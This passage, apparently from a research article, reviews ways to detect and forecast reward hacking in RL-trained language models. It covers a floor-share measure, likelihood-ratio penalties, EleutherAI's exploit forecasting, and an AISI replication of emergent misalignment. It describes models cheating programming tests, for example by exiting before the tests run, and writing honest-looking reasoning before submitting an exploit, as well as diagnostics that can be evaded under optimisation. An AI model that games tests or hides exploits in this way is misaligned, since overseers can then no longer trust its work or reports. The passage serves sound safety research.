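The floor share was the only measure that ordered the policies consistently. It was at most 0.05 for the benign policies, 0.12 for the degraded policy and 0.15 to 0.16 for the three hackers. The late-solving hacker made about 5.35 guesses per game, of which an average of 0.8 were ones A would almost never make. The benign improver had moved far enough from A to fail the ESS test, but only 1% of its guesses were at the floor. It mostly chose words that were also plausible under A, but in different proportions.

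This measure avoids two of the problems with whole-game ratios. It uses the new policy's own guesses, so it doesn't depend on A having played them. It is also calculated one guess at a time, so small differences don't multiply over a game. A similar measure for language models would be the share of tokens in the fine-tuned model's responses that have a very low probability under the base model. The cutoff would be a matter of judgment, because the exact floor in Wordle comes from the 15% of guesses that are random.

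The withdrawn policy weakens the pattern because its floor share was 0.12, the same as the degraded policy's, yet its true reward matched the ancestor's and it solved about 78% of its games. The author says nobody has yet tested two cases that could break the pattern: a hacker whose exploit uses plausible words, and a good policy that prefers unusual ones. The withdrawn policy comes close to the second.

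The way the author made the policies could also explain the order. All the hackers learned from teachers that pursued colored tiles, often with words that could not be the answer, while the benign improver learned from the same kind of teacher as the ancestor. The floor share might therefore distinguish familiar teachers from unfamiliar ones. All the hackers exploited the same proxy, and none emerged from reinforcement learning. The ratio measurements used a single random seed and a single policy A. The author calls the floor share a candidate pattern that is useful for choosing which policies to test first, not a detector of hacking.

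In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that diagnostics come under optimization pressure when developers use them to stop or penalize training. If a developer used a rise in the floor share this way, training could favor exploits made of plausible actions, which the floor share would miss.

### Hacking with plausible text

The first missing case has already been seen in larger language models. Yoon and colleagues rewarded a model for replies that were probable under the original model, and its replies became poor and repetitive. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in these replies were distinct, compared with 71% in the original model's replies. This model would have scored as safer than the original on a count of improbable tokens.

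Their remedy sets a lower and an upper limit on a reply's average log probability per token. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with the constraint and one without it. During training, a reply gets a bonus if its average lies between those of the two reference replies, and no bonus if its average is above both. The results for their smallest model show why both limits matter.

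| Training | Average log probability per token | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.50 | 3.98 |
| Both limits | −1.42 | 4.01 |
| No upper limit | −1.21 | 3.51 |
| No lower limit | −6.83 | 2.16 |

Quality was highest when log probability stayed close to its original level, and fell when log probability moved higher or lower. This pattern is partly built into the experiment, because the reward with both limits is designed to keep replies near that level. Results from such a reward also cannot show whether a good model trained another way would stay there.

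Yoon and colleagues also found the more familiar pattern in publicly released models that came from ordinary development, not from an attempt to produce hackers. They compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning that included instruction-following tasks. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers, and its replies had a lower log probability under the earlier version. Like the team's other log probabilities, these log probabilities cannot be converted into W.

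### Penalizing or weighting by the ratio

If large ratios can lead to hacking, penalizing them should reduce it. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared win rates for five training runs with a chi-squared penalty and five with a KL penalty, using the best penalty strength for each. The win rate is how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Penalty | Median win rate | Range over five runs |
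|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| KL | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |

One of the five runs under the KL penalty hacked its reward, and none did under the chi-squared penalty. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but one run in five could easily be chance.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used whole-response ratios to keep the reward model accurate as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data. They retrained the reward model on the same human preferences, giving more weight to the pairs of responses that the current policy was more likely to write. In theory, the weight for a pair is the product of the two responses' values of W.

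They could not use these weights directly because the variance was too high, so they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a product of e^100 into a weight of about 1.1. This makes the weighting almost uniform and leaves very little of the original ratio. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave similar or slightly lower win rates.

The method still beat ordinary training in most of Ackermann and colleagues' tests, but the weights may explain only part of the improvement. They also changed the KL penalty after each stage so that it measured distance from the most recent policy. On a summarization task, with one run per variant, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. They did not publish the ratios, so their results include no measurement of the tail for the overoptimized policies.

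### Forecasting exploits during training

In their experiment on programs that cheat their tests, researchers at EleutherAI also used likelihood ratios to look for exploits at successive checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20b, before the exploits became common. Each problem came with a flawed test and a secure one, and a program counted as an exploit if it passed only the flawed test.

The researchers trained a second copy of the model, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning. They let the donor reason before answering and used the opening words of its reasoning to start the subject model's response. If the subject model went on to write an exploit, the response's importance weight was the probability of those opening words under the subject model divided by their probability under the donor.

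| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between 60 and 100,000 times too low. They typically used between one and ten successful exploits. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. Late in training, the estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The researchers describe the weights as very heavy-tailed.

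They traced the early errors to the donor's reasoning, which usually mentioned the exploit within a few words. Most of the subject model's early exploits did not begin that way. Direct sampling at checkpoint 15 found 56 exploits, and 35 of them contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. These exploits seemed to happen by accident during otherwise ordinary attempts. The donor almost never produced this kind of reasoning, so the most probable routes to an exploit were missing from the sample.

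The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level for predicting, from the first few checkpoints, which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses. With reasoning from the donor, the trend ranked all six types that did so above all ten cases that did not, which gives a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.82 with reasoning from a donor of another model family and 0.52 with reasoning written by Claude.

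However, eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits, and only two came from the model that had learned to exploit. The task was therefore mostly to tell one kind of training from another. The researchers say a realistic test would have to predict exploits within a single reinforcement-learning run.

*SimHack* (2026) uses responses sampled before reinforcement learning to forecast when hacking will start. It estimates the probability of correct, hacking and other responses to each prompt, then simulates how training changes these probabilities. If a prompt's sample contains no hacking responses, it substitutes a small positive probability of hacking, so the forecast for the rarest exploits starts from an assumed value.

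Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculate how many expert labels it takes to find such exploits. In their simplified model, a flawed judge overrates K bad outputs whose total probability under the base model is ε, and each label corrects the judge only on the labeled output. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, their theorem implies that after 71,000 base-model outputs are labeled, the judge would probably still make enough errors for the trained model to produce bad outputs more than 10% of the time.

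About 1,500 labels are enough to correct the flawed judge if the labeled outputs come from the envelope distribution, which takes a model already optimized for that judge and shifts some probability toward the model's rarer outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the hacking, but correcting it with base-model samples did not.

### The open replication

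Measuring W on models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning would test the hypothesis more directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes models that might make this possible. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, used open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly on unrelated tests, a pattern known as emergent misalignment.

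Golechha and colleagues made their programming tasks vulnerable to three exploits, such as ending the program before the tests ran. When the prompt described the exploits but told the model not to use them, all four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tried. In another version, the models learned about the exploits from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents and saw no description in the prompt. Both OLMo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The contrast with the seven Wordle runs suggests that knowing about an exploit in advance makes a large difference, though the tasks and models also differed.

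The team recorded KL divergences and importance sampling ratios during training, but their write-up contains no values for the ratios and does not specify which two models were used to compute them. Each model was trained on responses from a slightly older version of itself, so the ratios may be between successive versions of the model rather than between the trained model and its base.

The team found that models trained with a KL penalty more often wrote reasoning that seemed to solve the problem honestly, then submitted an exploit anyway, while models trained without the penalty were more likely to mention the exploit in their reasoning. The team based this finding on a few pairs of runs and presents it as tentative. One possible explanation is that honest-looking reasoning stays close to the base model's text and so incurs little penalty. If so, the largest token ratios would be concentrated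 in the final program, and the ordinary variation of a long reasoning passage could hide them in the whole-response ratio.

The researchers have published some of their checkpoints and sampled responses, so others could calculate W for at least some of the hacked models. They also trained control models the same way but with the exploits disabled. Comparing the two groups would remove many of the training differences that complicate the Wordle results, but it would still require checks on response length and distance from the base model.
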